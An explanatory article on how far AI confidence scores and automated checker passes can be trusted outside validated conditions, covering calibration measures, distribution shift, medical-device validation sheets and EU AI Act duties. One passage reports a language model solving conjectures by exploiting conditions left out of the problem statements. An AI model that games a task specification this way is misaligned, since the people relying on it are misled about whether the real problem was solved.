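# Using AI confidence scores and automated checker outputs outside the conditions where they were validated

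## What a confidence score, a checker and a validation study tell you

Many AI systems give each output a confidence score, a number that estimates how likely the output is to be right or how likely some event is. Automated checkers are programs that pass or fail another system's output, and they range from software test suites to language models that grade other language models' work. Organisations use both to decide what can go ahead without human review. The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* describes a common arrangement in which predictions with confidence above 95% proceed automatically, those between 70% and 95% may trigger another check, and those below 70% get close human oversight or a cautious default.

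Such a rule is usually based on a test of how well the score or the checker performed. The test covered a particular population, equipment, software version, task, workflow and decision. These are the validated conditions. Suppose the system gives a confidence score of 0.9, or the checker reports a pass, in a hospital or a codebase where nobody has tested it. What actions would that result justify?

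A confidence score or a checker's pass means little by itself. To interpret a score of 0.9 or a pass, you need to know how often outputs with that score turned out to be right, or how often the checker made mistakes. Those counts were made under conditions other than yours. Whether they still hold under your conditions is a factual question, and the answer depends a good deal on the type of score and what has changed.

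### Where scores come from

A classifier, such as one that sorts chest X-rays, computes a raw number $z_k$ for each possible class $k$. The softmax function turns these numbers into shares, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the largest share serves as the confidence score. The shares add up to one for any image, even one that isn't an X-ray, so a score of 0.9 doesn't by itself mean that the classifier is right 90% of the time. Training can still produce good scores. *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a small model for fast decisions, reports that answers with a plain softmax score above 0.9 were right 97.4% of the time. When training falls short, developers often divide every $z_k$ by a constant, the temperature, which they tune on held-out data. This makes the scores more or less extreme without changing the predicted class. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compare this method with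 others in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*

A clinical risk model uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of an event. EuroSCORE, for instance, estimates the chance that a patient dies in hospital after heart surgery. Such estimates are based fairly directly on how often the event happened among past patients. This is a strength, but it also means the estimates may not hold for patients who differ from those past patients.

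Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and computes a similarity score from how close two lists are. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) warns against reading this score as a probability or a percentage match, since every vendor has its own scale. Scales from 0 to 1 are common, but some run from 2 to 3 or from 0 to 19,000. Converting the scores to one scale would still not make them probabilities. In *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, Brown and Russell (2026) point out that training only pushes photographs of the same person closer together than photographs of different people, so the same score can correspond to different chances of a true match for different faces.

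The National Physical Laboratory cautions in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), its test of the software behind the Police National Database, that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. This matters in British policing, where some forces run live face recognition at a threshold of 0.6, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.7 gave a false candidate in 32.6% of searches for people who were not in the reference set.

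A language model's stated confidence is generated text, like the rest of its answer, and a stated 90% does not correspond to a fixed accuracy across models and tasks. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models named the author of a text and stated their confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17.5% confidence and was right 27.0% of the time, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 23.0% and was right 16.7% of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% and was right 5% of the time. On a question-answering task in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old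 Write?* (2026), where models judged the age of a text's author, stated confidence was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

### Calibration

If a calibrated system gives ten X-rays a score of 0.9 for pneumonia, about nine of the ten patients have pneumonia. If only six do, the system is overconfident at that level. You can't tell from the score which patients are the exceptions. Ten cases are far too few to judge calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated system would get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases with the rarer outcome.

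The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the $N$ cases into bands by score. For each band $b$, with $n_b$ cases, take the gap between the average score $\bar p_b$ and the share that turned out right $\bar y_b$, and weight it by the size of the band:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b\rvert$$

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, assign a probability to each, and then try to resolve them. The model resolved nine of the 87 problems that counted after an audit.

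| Stated chance | Problems | Mean score | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The weighted gaps come to 0.513, on a scale where zero is perfect.

ECE is known to change with the choice of bands and to be unreliable on small test sets, and its usual form covers only the top answer. It also averages over different kinds of cases. In *GLiDE*, the overall ECE is 2.0%, but it is 1.8% on language tasks and 7.5% on knowledge tasks. Less obviously, ECE doesn't measure how useful the scores are. A model that had given each of the 87 conjectures a 9/87 chance would have an ECE of zero but would be no help in choosing which to try.

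The Brier score needs no bands. With $y_i$ equal to 1 if case $i$ turned out right and 0 if not, it is the average squared miss:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting an honest belief. For that reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure for 15 language models on 200 four-option questions. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected result of guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. On the conjectures, the score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 that results from stating 0.5 every time.

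What the Brier score hides is the reason for a bad result, because it mixes several things. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the standard way of separating them. In a band where the score is $p$ and the true frequency is $q$, the expected squared miss is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The first term is miscalibration. Sum the second over all bands and it equals the variance of the outcomes as a whole, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, less the amount by which the bands' frequencies differ from the overall frequency $\bar y$. So:

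$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b w_b(p_b-q_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b w_b(q_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

where $w_b$ is the share of cases in band $b$. For the conjectures this works out at roughly 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093, so nearly all the damage is miscalibration. The uncertainty term belongs to the cases and not to the model. It shrinks when an outcome is rare, and a lower Brier score at a new site may therefore mean only that the event hardly ever happens there.

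### Ranking is a separate skill

The table also shows that problems with higher scores were solved more often. ECE does not measure this pattern, but AUROC, which medical papers call the c-statistic, does. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random scores get 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gets 1. Khaitan and colleagues report 0.714. Four of the 17 problems with a score of 0.75 or more were solved, compared with five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the highest-scoring problems, but not to treat the scores as probabilities of success.

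AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. It therefore cannot show the error rates at the threshold an organisation uses, a limitation that *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) stresses.

A score's calibration can also worsen over time while its ranking stays accurate. Van Calster and colleagues report that EuroSCORE kept an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85 across more than 300,000 heart operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over that period, its average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The score would still have worked well for putting patients in order of risk, but a surgeon who refused to operate above a fixed predicted risk would have turned away more and more people who could have survived. Van Calster and colleagues judge calibration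 to be generally more fragile than ranking when place or time changes, so a score is more likely to remain useful in new conditions if the decision needs only an ordering rather than a probability.

### When the output is yes or no

A threshold turns a score into a verdict, and a checker gives a verdict directly. Three rates describe how good verdicts are. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) has the counts for a language model that graded answers to legal questions, set against human graders, as percentages of all answers:

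| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Model grader: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that get a positive verdict. Here a positive case is a correct answer. The grader passed 61.2 of the 72.0 correct answers, so its sensitivity is 85%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that get a negative verdict. The grader rejected 27.1 of the 28.0 incorrect answers, so its specificity is 97%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive verdicts that are right. Of the 62.1 answers the grader passed, 61.2 were correct, so its PPV is 98.6%.

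PPV is what a person holding a "pass" wants to know, and it depends on how common good work was to begin with. If $\pi$ is the share of cases that are truly positive,

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

If the same grader scores a batch in which one answer in ten is correct, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its PPV drops to about 75%.

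Published figures often mix these rates. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 live face recognition alerts by London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were true, a PPV of 99.5%, and gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%. Both figures are based on the same ten false alerts. The false positive rate divides them by more than three million, presumably the number of faces that passed the cameras, so it is of little use in deciding how far an officer should trust an alert.

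### Kinds of checker and their two errors

A test suite runs a program and compares the results with the expected results. A safety filter or monitor sorts text or actions into allowed and forbidden, usually using its own score and threshold. A language model used as a judge reads the work and outputs an assessment. A proof checker such as Lean verifies that each step of a formal proof follows from the last.

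Any checker can pass bad work or fail good work, and the balance between these errors varies widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites one language-model verifier that passed 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and failed 16.2% of right ones, and another that passed 2.0% and failed 39.2%. Judges seem to be too lenient more often than too strict. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors by the three best judges were wrongful passes. The legal grader above was more often too strict.

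How much bad work gets through depends on how often the system errs as well as on the checker. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) expresses this as the probability that the work is wrong times the probability that the checker accepts wrong work. If the lenient verifier checks a system that errs on a tenth of its tasks, about 4% of the work it passes is wrong. If the system errs on half its tasks, 29% is wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much bad work gets through, since a checker that passed everything would be 90% accurate on the first system's work.

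Proof checkers hardly ever accept an invalid proof. Their weak point is that the statement being proved may not match the intended problem. In the conjecture study, two of the model's answers were correct for the problems as written, but they exploited the absence of conditions that the researchers had left out. Khaitan and colleagues counted neither as a solution. In fields such as aviation, engineers must formally qualify a checking tool before its pass can replace a manual review.

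### What a validation study establishes

A validation study gives an average over the cases in its sample, under the conditions it describes, for one version of the software. In the police database test, the National Physical Laboratory ran version 5.5 of one company's product on photographs of 401 people, mostly sharp and well posed, against a reference set of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 0.8, the software found the right person in 99.0% of searches where that person was in the set, and gave a false candidate in 2.7% of searches where the person was not. The 2.7% is an average that includes rates of 0.04% for White subjects and 9.9% for Black women. At a threshold of 0.9, the software gave no false candidates in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could still be about one in 1,300, or higher because the photographs came from so few people.

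The study states its conditions carefully, so the problem is how people read the word "validated". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* says that people wrongly take it as a sign of approval for clinical use. Van Calster and colleagues call a single external validation a snapshot. Their best evidence is a model of death from Covid-19 that researchers tested in 24 cohorts across 16 countries. Because the results varied so much, they expected the ratio of actual to predicted deaths in a new cohort to lie anywhere between 0.23 and 1.89. A hospital with results from only one of those cohorts could not have known that range. So "never truly validated" is a fair description of one-site studies, but less fair to studies that cover many sites and report how much the results varied.

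### Three ways conditions can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the data behind the validation and the data the system now meets. It comes in three basic forms.

Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, while cases of each outcome look the same as before. Imagine a phone app that judges from a cough whether the caller has flu. Flu sounds the same in July as in January but is much less common. Suppose half the callers had flu in the winter when the developers validated the app, and a score of 0.9 was right nine times in ten. If one caller in ten has flu in July, the odds that a caller with that score has flu fall ninefold, from nine to one to even. The app still gives these callers a score of 0.9, but only half of them have flu.

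In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Suppose a plant-identification app that did well on garden flowers now gets mostly woodland ones. The correct label for a bluebell hasn't changed, but the app may have seen few of them. Calibration can also get worse when familiar inputs appear in new proportions. Someone who asked the model in *GLiDE* mainly knowledge questions would get much worse calibration than the headline figure, even though the model hadn't changed.

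Concept shift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct output. For example, a journey planner has learned that the drive across town at eight in the morning takes forty minutes. After a new bridge opens, the same drive at the same hour takes twenty-five.

Real changes are seldom of only one kind. In an ovarian cancer study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. That difference looks like label shift. The patients themselves must have differed too, because the models ranked them less well at the other centres, and label shift alone does not change AUROC.

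Some shifts don't show up in the inputs a person would think to inspect. The same article describes a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, pain and similar traits, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched on hospital factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. Much of the model's apparent skill at reading bones came from patterns in one hospital system's routine, so X-rays from a hospital with other routines could look ordinary and still get scores that are almost meaningless.

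## Writing down the conditions that were validated

A hospital can spot a difference like that only if it knows where and how the developers tested the system. Some of this information is in the intended use, which is the maker's statement of the product's purpose and circumstances of use, and the basis for its legal authorisation. The rest is in the validation study. The two don't always match, so both belong on one sheet.

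EyeArt, for example, is software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage caused by diabetes. The US medical regulator, the FDA (2023), cleared version 2.2.0 for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A study for that clearance excluded people with lasting visual impairment in either eye or past laser treatment to the retina. An adult with diabetes and lasting visual impairment in one eye can therefore fall within the intended use, even though the study has no data on such patients.

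Whoever fills in the sheet starts with the maker's intended use, instructions and warnings. They then record what the researchers tested, using the study's entry criteria, its table of participants and its method for deciding the right answer. If the intended use covers conditions the study didn't test, they note the gap. If neither the maker's documents nor the study states a condition, they write "not stated" and ask the maker. That condition doesn't count as validated until the maker answers.

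It also matters which data the performance figures come from. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) points out that machine-learning developers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during development. In US device regulation, the word means confirming with objective evidence that a product meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Results from the two kinds of validation are easy to confuse in the guidance's made-up example of a heart-disease screening model. The model's sensitivity is 87% on data from its development and 84% in a separate study of 25,000 patients, but the table comparing it with an older product uses the 87%.

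### The sheet for an authorised device

On 2 July 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy without a specialist reading the photographs. The clearance covers its use only with iCare's DRSPlus camera and only in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. The table lists the conditions that a sheet should cover, with the entries for this device.

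| Condition | What to record | iPredict-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Population and outcome frequency | Who took part, whom the researchers excluded, how many had the outcome | People aged 22 to 92 with diabetes; 24.7% had more than mild retinopathy |
| Input equipment and quality | Make, model and settings; what happens to poor inputs | DRSPlus, two photographs per eye, undilated pupils; 99.1% of patients had usable images |
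| Task and right answer | What the output means, and who decided whether it was right | More than mild retinopathy, by majority vote of three expert graders with more detailed images |
| Software version | The version tested, for every component | 4.0 |
| Threshold | The score at which the output changes, and who can alter it | Users see "detected" or "not detected", not a score |
| Workflow | Who operates the system, where, with what training | Staff in primary care or endocrinology clinics, with at most half an hour of self-training |
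| Decision | What someone does differently because of the output | Whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist |

Under these conditions, iPredict-DR detected disease in 184 of the 215 people who had it (85.6% sensitivity) and gave a negative result to 602 of the 656 who did not (91.8% specificity).

Several of these entries need care. "Adults" here means people aged 22 or older, so a clinic that includes 18-year-olds has gone beyond the study. The outcome frequency may reflect how the study recruited people. In the trial of IDx-DR, an earlier device for the same task, the researchers recruited some people with high blood sugar to find more disease, according to a transcript of the FDA's 2018 decision published by Innolitics. Of the 819 people they could fully analyse, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The proportion in an ordinary clinic might be much lower.

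The definition of the right answer can also change the results. IDx-DR's sensitivity, corrected for the selective recruitment, was 87.2% when graders used photographs alone to decide who had the disease, and 85.9% when they also used scans that show swelling in the retina. For iPredict-DR, the definition isn't clear. iHealthScreen's public summary lists level 20 on the standard severity scale as both negative and positive. This is probably a mistake, since the IDx-DR and EyeArt studies counted level 35 and above as positive, but a clinic should ask iHealthScreen which level it used.

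The equipment entry should name exact models. IDx-DR's 2018 authorisation covered only the Topcon NW400. The FDA cleared another product, AEYE-DS, for that camera and the Optomed Aurora. When EyeArt's maker wanted to add the NW400 to the two Canon models EyeArt already supported, it ran a clinical study with both makes. Sensitivity was 95.9% with the Canon cameras and 94.4% with the Topcon, and specificity was 86.4% and 91.1% respectively. The confidence intervals overlap, so the cameras may perform equally well, but the maker needed data from 171 people to support that conclusion.

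### The decision the output was meant to inform

The last row of the table is easy to overlook because the decision can change while the inputs and the software stay the same. Of the 238 people in whom iPredict-DR detected disease, 54 didn't have it by the graders' standard. If a positive result leads to an appointment with an eye specialist, those 54 people lose some time and may worry. If a clinic started treatment based on the result, they would be treated for a disease they don't have. The output also doesn't separate moderate from severe disease, and the study didn't test whether it could show which patients need treatment. Using a triage score to decide on treatment is therefore outside the conditions where it was validated, even if the inputs are familiar.

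A clinic could also rely too heavily on a negative result, for instance by cancelling a patient's regular eye examinations. Of the 633 people with a negative result, 31 had the disease. IDx-DR came with a warning that it does not screen for glaucoma, for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk.

The same applies to automated checkers. Suppose a software team has measured how many faults get past its test suite and human reviewers together. Those figures support sending code that passes the tests on to the reviewers, but not releasing it without review, even though the tests and the code are the same.

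### Model cards and operational design domains

A model card is a short summary of what a model is for, how well it performed and on what data. The example card in the FDA's draft guidance covers most of the items in the table above, including the intended users, the stage of the clinical workflow, the degree of automation, the accuracy and the groups with little data, but it has no line for the threshold. The FDA doesn't require a card, and it warns makers not to treat the example as a template.

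The guidance also contains a completed card for the made-up heart-disease model, which works on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The card names four compatible ECG machines and limits use to patients over 22. It discloses that only 10% of participants were under 40, so the model's performance in that group may not be fully known. The study also excluded people with pacemakers, but the indications for use don't mention this. The card gives a positive predictive value of 55.3% but omits the share of patients in the validation study who had the disease, which a clinic needs to tell whether the 55.3% is a fair guide for its own patients. The longer summary around the card gives that share as 20%, and the FDA calculates there that among 1,000 such patients the model would flag 168 correctly and 136 wrongly.

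In transport, the closest equivalent to intended use is the operational design domain, the stated conditions (such as roads, weather and speeds) for which the maker designed an automated function. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, the type and condition of the roads, the speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Few medical statements of intended use describe physical conditions in that much detail.

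The description is also used while the vehicle is running. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves, the parking system must check the conditions against its domain before it starts, the manufacturer must choose test scenarios that suit the domain, and the operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to it. A clinic with iPredict-DR depends more on its staff, who can upload photographs by drag and drop and so need to know which camera took them.

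An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system should work, but tests sample only some of them. A sheet for a self-parking car therefore needs to list both the conditions the maker intends and the conditions somebody tested, just as a sheet for a medical device does.

### Conditions that are hard to state

A study may have tested two conditions separately but not together. The European parking tests did both, putting a small object behind a curve, then on a ramp, and then behind a curve on a ramp, but no study can do this for every combination. The FDA's hypothetical ECG study reports results for six age bands, four makes of machine and five hospitals, one factor at a time. This gives 15 sets of results for 120 possible combinations. If each hospital owned only one make of machine, most of those combinations never occurred in the study.

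Almost every patient involves some untested combination of conditions, so it would be unreasonable to treat all such combinations as unvalidated. It is better to look for the ones that have a reason to go wrong. For example, pupils get smaller with age and let less light into the eye, so a system might do well on average with a particular retinal camera, and on average with older patients, but badly with that camera on older patients. There is a hint of this sort of problem in the IDx-DR trial, where the patients whose results the researchers couldn't analyse differed from the rest in the state of their lenses. Users can ask the maker how many patients with such a combination took part and what their results were. If the maker doesn't know, they can write "tested separately, not together".

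Rare groups within the stated population are a similar problem. The iPredict-DR study included 42 people with type 1 diabetes among its 886 participants. If they had retinopathy at the average rate, about ten of them had it. Even if the software had detected all ten, its true sensitivity for such patients could be as low as 70%. The EyeArt camera study had one Asian participant. Finding no difference between groups means little when the groups are this small. The IDx-DR study found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but only 1.6% of its participants, about 14 people, were Asian. These patients are all within the intended use, so a clinic may well decide to test them. The sheet should give the number of people next to each group, so that nobody assumes a group was adequately tested just because it was included.

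The software version can change without anyone at the clinic noticing. iPredict-DR analyses photographs on a remote server, and the supplier of such a system could replace the model with no visible change on the clinic's computer. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives separate version numbers for the device's analysis system, web service and local program, and only the local program runs at the clinic. From version 2.0 to version 2.3, sensitivity and specificity each rose by less than one percentage point, but the share of patients who got a usable result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%. A clinic that tests a thousand people would have about 12 more to photograph again or refer.

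An update can also change the intended use. EyeArt 2.1.0 was for people never diagnosed with *more than mild* retinopathy, while version 2.2.0 is for people never diagnosed with any retinopathy. If a clinic upgraded to use the new camera, the intended use would no longer cover its patients with known mild disease.

Makers of medical devices can ask the FDA to authorise certain changes in advance, under a predetermined change control plan. The FDA has authorised no such plan for iPredict-DR, according to the device's entry in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database (2026). Other suppliers matter too, because a change in the equipment that feeds the AI can affect its performance without users noticing, according to the draft guidance. A customer should ask for the version number of the component that produces the output, and for notice before it changes. If the supplier won't give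 the number, the customer should record it as "unknown" on the sheet.

Writing the sheet is harder still for general-purpose language models, because people use the same model to summarise letters, write code and answer medical questions, and nobody could list all its uses. The solution is to write the sheet for one use rather than for the model. Suppose a clinic wants a model to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. The population is the clinic's letters, and the equipment is whatever turns them into text. The version has to include the model, the prompt and any documents the model can look up, because changing any of them can change the output. Doctors can sort a few hundred letters themselves and compare their results with the model's.

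A good score on a general benchmark suggests that such a test is worth running, but it can't replace the test, because performance differs too much between tasks. A chatbot that takes any question can't have a complete sheet, so the clinic can only list the kinds of question that somebody has tested and has to treat the rest as untested.

### A screening system moves to a new setting

Imagine a system that gives each retinal photograph a confidence score for disease and flags the patient if the score is above a threshold. Its makers validated it in referral clinics, where 20% of patients had the disease. A health service now wants to use it for community screening, where 2% have the disease and staff use a different camera. The filled-in sheet might look like this.

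| Condition | Validated | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients whom a doctor has referred to an eye clinic | People who come for a routine check |
| Outcome frequency | 20% diseased | 2% diseased |
| Equipment and quality | Camera A, with trained photographers | Camera B, with community staff; image quality unknown |
| Task and right answer | Disease present, according to a specialist's examination | Same |
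| Software version | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Threshold | The maker's preset value | Same |
| Workflow | A specialist sees every patient the same day | No specialist on site |
| Decision | Whom the specialist sees first | Who gets a referral at all |
| Sensitivity | 90% | Not measured |
| Specificity | 95% | Not measured |

The 90% and the 95% don't belong in the right-hand column, even though the software and the threshold are the same, because nobody has tested the system with camera B or on people who come for a routine check. Even if both figures held, the drop in prevalence from 20% to 2% would make a flagged person less likely to have the disease. The errors would also be more serious. In the referral clinic, the system misses one diseased patient in ten, but the specialist sees that patient later the same day, whereas a patient missed in the community goes home without seeing a specialist.

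## Whether product and safety law allows use outside those conditions

A health service that starts community screening before anyone has tested the system there may or may not be breaking the law, depending on the country, the type of product, and whether the service alters the software or only uses it differently. The rules can also differ for makers and users, since a law may forbid a company to advertise a use that a doctor remains free to choose.

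Product law mostly concerns the intended use, which can be broader than the validated conditions, as with EyeArt, so a use can be lawful even though nobody has validated it. There can also be good evidence for a use that the maker never submitted for authorisation.

### When the EU AI Act starts to apply

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed requirements are for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first group consists of systems with a purpose that the Act lists, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and scoring credit. The second group consists of products under EU safety law, or safety components of such products, that need an outside assessment before sale, including many medical devices.

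These requirements don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment adopted on 29 June 2026. Pala (2026) reported that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as a CV-ranking tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, which would usually include retinal screening software.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system on the market before a cut-off date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the original starting date, so anyone relying on this exemption would need to check the date in the amended Act.

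Medical software is already subject to the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which forbids manufacturers to suggest uses outside a device's intended purpose. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device on the market takes on a manufacturer's duties under the regulation.

### What the maker must provide under the AI Act

The Act calls the maker the "provider" and an organisation that uses the system the "deployer". Much of what Article 13 requires in the maker's instructions for use belongs on the sheet described in the last section. The instructions must give the intended purpose, the accuracy measured in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also cover risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that people can be expected to attempt. If a maker knows that clinics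 tend to use whatever camera they already own, and this could harm patients, the instructions should cover that risk.

The requirements are weaker for input specifications, information about the test data and performance for particular groups, which the maker has to report only "when appropriate". A user may therefore receive complete, lawful instructions and still not know which cameras were used in the study.

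The vocabulary is also easy to misread, as it is in American device regulation. Article 3 defines "validation data" as data for evaluating and tuning a system during development, and "testing data" as data for an independent evaluation before sale. A hospital that wants to know how the finished product performed should ask for the results on the testing data.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the maker must declare the accuracy in the instructions. Recital 74 explains that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose. A system intended for referral clinics could therefore comply even if it performed badly in community screening. Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the environment where they operate. That might cover an occasional blurred photograph,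 but it probably doesn't require the system to work with a camera the maker never intended.

Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking for oneself. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

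Under these rules, adding a human reviewer does not permit a user to use a tool outside the conditions where it was validated. A clinic with an excellent human check still has to follow the tool's instructions.

### What the user must do

Article 26 sets out users' main duties. Users must take measures to ensure that they use a high-risk system according to its instructions, and they must assign competent people with enough authority to oversee it. They must also monitor the system's operation and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Someone may later need those logs to find out which version of the software produced a score and from what input.

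If users control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The health service in the screening example chooses the camera and the people it invites, so it has considerable control over the input data. If the maker intended the system for referred patients photographed with camera A, it would be hard to argue that photographs of the general public taken with camera B are representative.

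The test is again the intended purpose, though, which the maker can define broadly. The legal definition includes the specific context and conditions of use, and it draws on sales materials and technical documentation as well as the instructions. A user should therefore read the brochure too. If the maker advertises "screening in any setting" there and nothing in its other documents contradicts this, community use may well be within the intended purpose, even if all the evidence comes from referral clinics. Article 26 then gives the user little reason to stop before problems appear.

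If users have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the authority and the maker or distributor. They must also report serious incidents immediately. The suspension duty is worded to cover use in accordance with the instructions, so a clinic that finds the system failing with a camera the instructions exclude has no explicit duty to suspend under that clause. But the clinic was already in breach when it used the camera, and the obvious way to end the breach is to stop using the system with it.

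### When the user takes on the maker's duties

A user can also become the provider in law, with everything that entails. Article 25 gives three ways for this to happen:

- The user puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- The user makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
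- The user changes the intended purpose of a system that has not been classified as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the maker did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

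Applied to some common cases, the rules seem to work out like this:

| What the user does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Uses an unaltered high-risk system with a camera that the instructions exclude | Breach of Article 26 |
| Retrains a high-risk system in a way the original assessment didn't foresee, and its accuracy for some groups drops below what the Act requires | The user becomes the provider |
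| Builds a tool that ranks job applicants on top of a general chatbot that isn't classified as high-risk | The user becomes the provider |
| Uses a low-risk system for a different low-risk purpose | Neither |

The table omits the hard case, in which a user takes a high-risk system intended for one listed purpose, such as scoring exams, and uses it unaltered for another, such as choosing whom to hire. Read literally, the Act makes this only a breach of Article 26. A substantial modification has to be "a change to an AI system", and nobody has changed the system. The Act also defines the intended purpose as the one the maker specified, and calls use outside it misuse.

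But the literal reading is strange, because a company that turned a harmless program into a hiring tool would take on all the maker's duties, while one that turned an exam-scoring program into a hiring tool would not. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, argues that the Act's structure suggests a shift from one listed purpose to another is substantial. This seems the safer assumption for a user. Using a system for the same diagnosis but with a new camera or a different group of patients looks more like a plain breach. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point in practice, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

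Schnurr also gives an example showing that whether a change counts as a substantial modification can depend heavily on the original assessment. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data that the developers never validated it on, and adds a feature that analyses video. Together these changes are likely to amount to a substantial modification. It's much less clear whether it would be one if HR only used the system for all job roles, or only retrained it every year on recent applications.

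In another of Schnurr's variants, which is highly relevant to confidence scores, HR lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. No code or training data has changed, but different people now get interviews, and the error rates at the new cut-off may be unknown. Whether this counts as a substantial modification probably depends on whether the original assessment covered that range of settings. Users who can choose a threshold should ask the vendor which thresholds the assessment covered.

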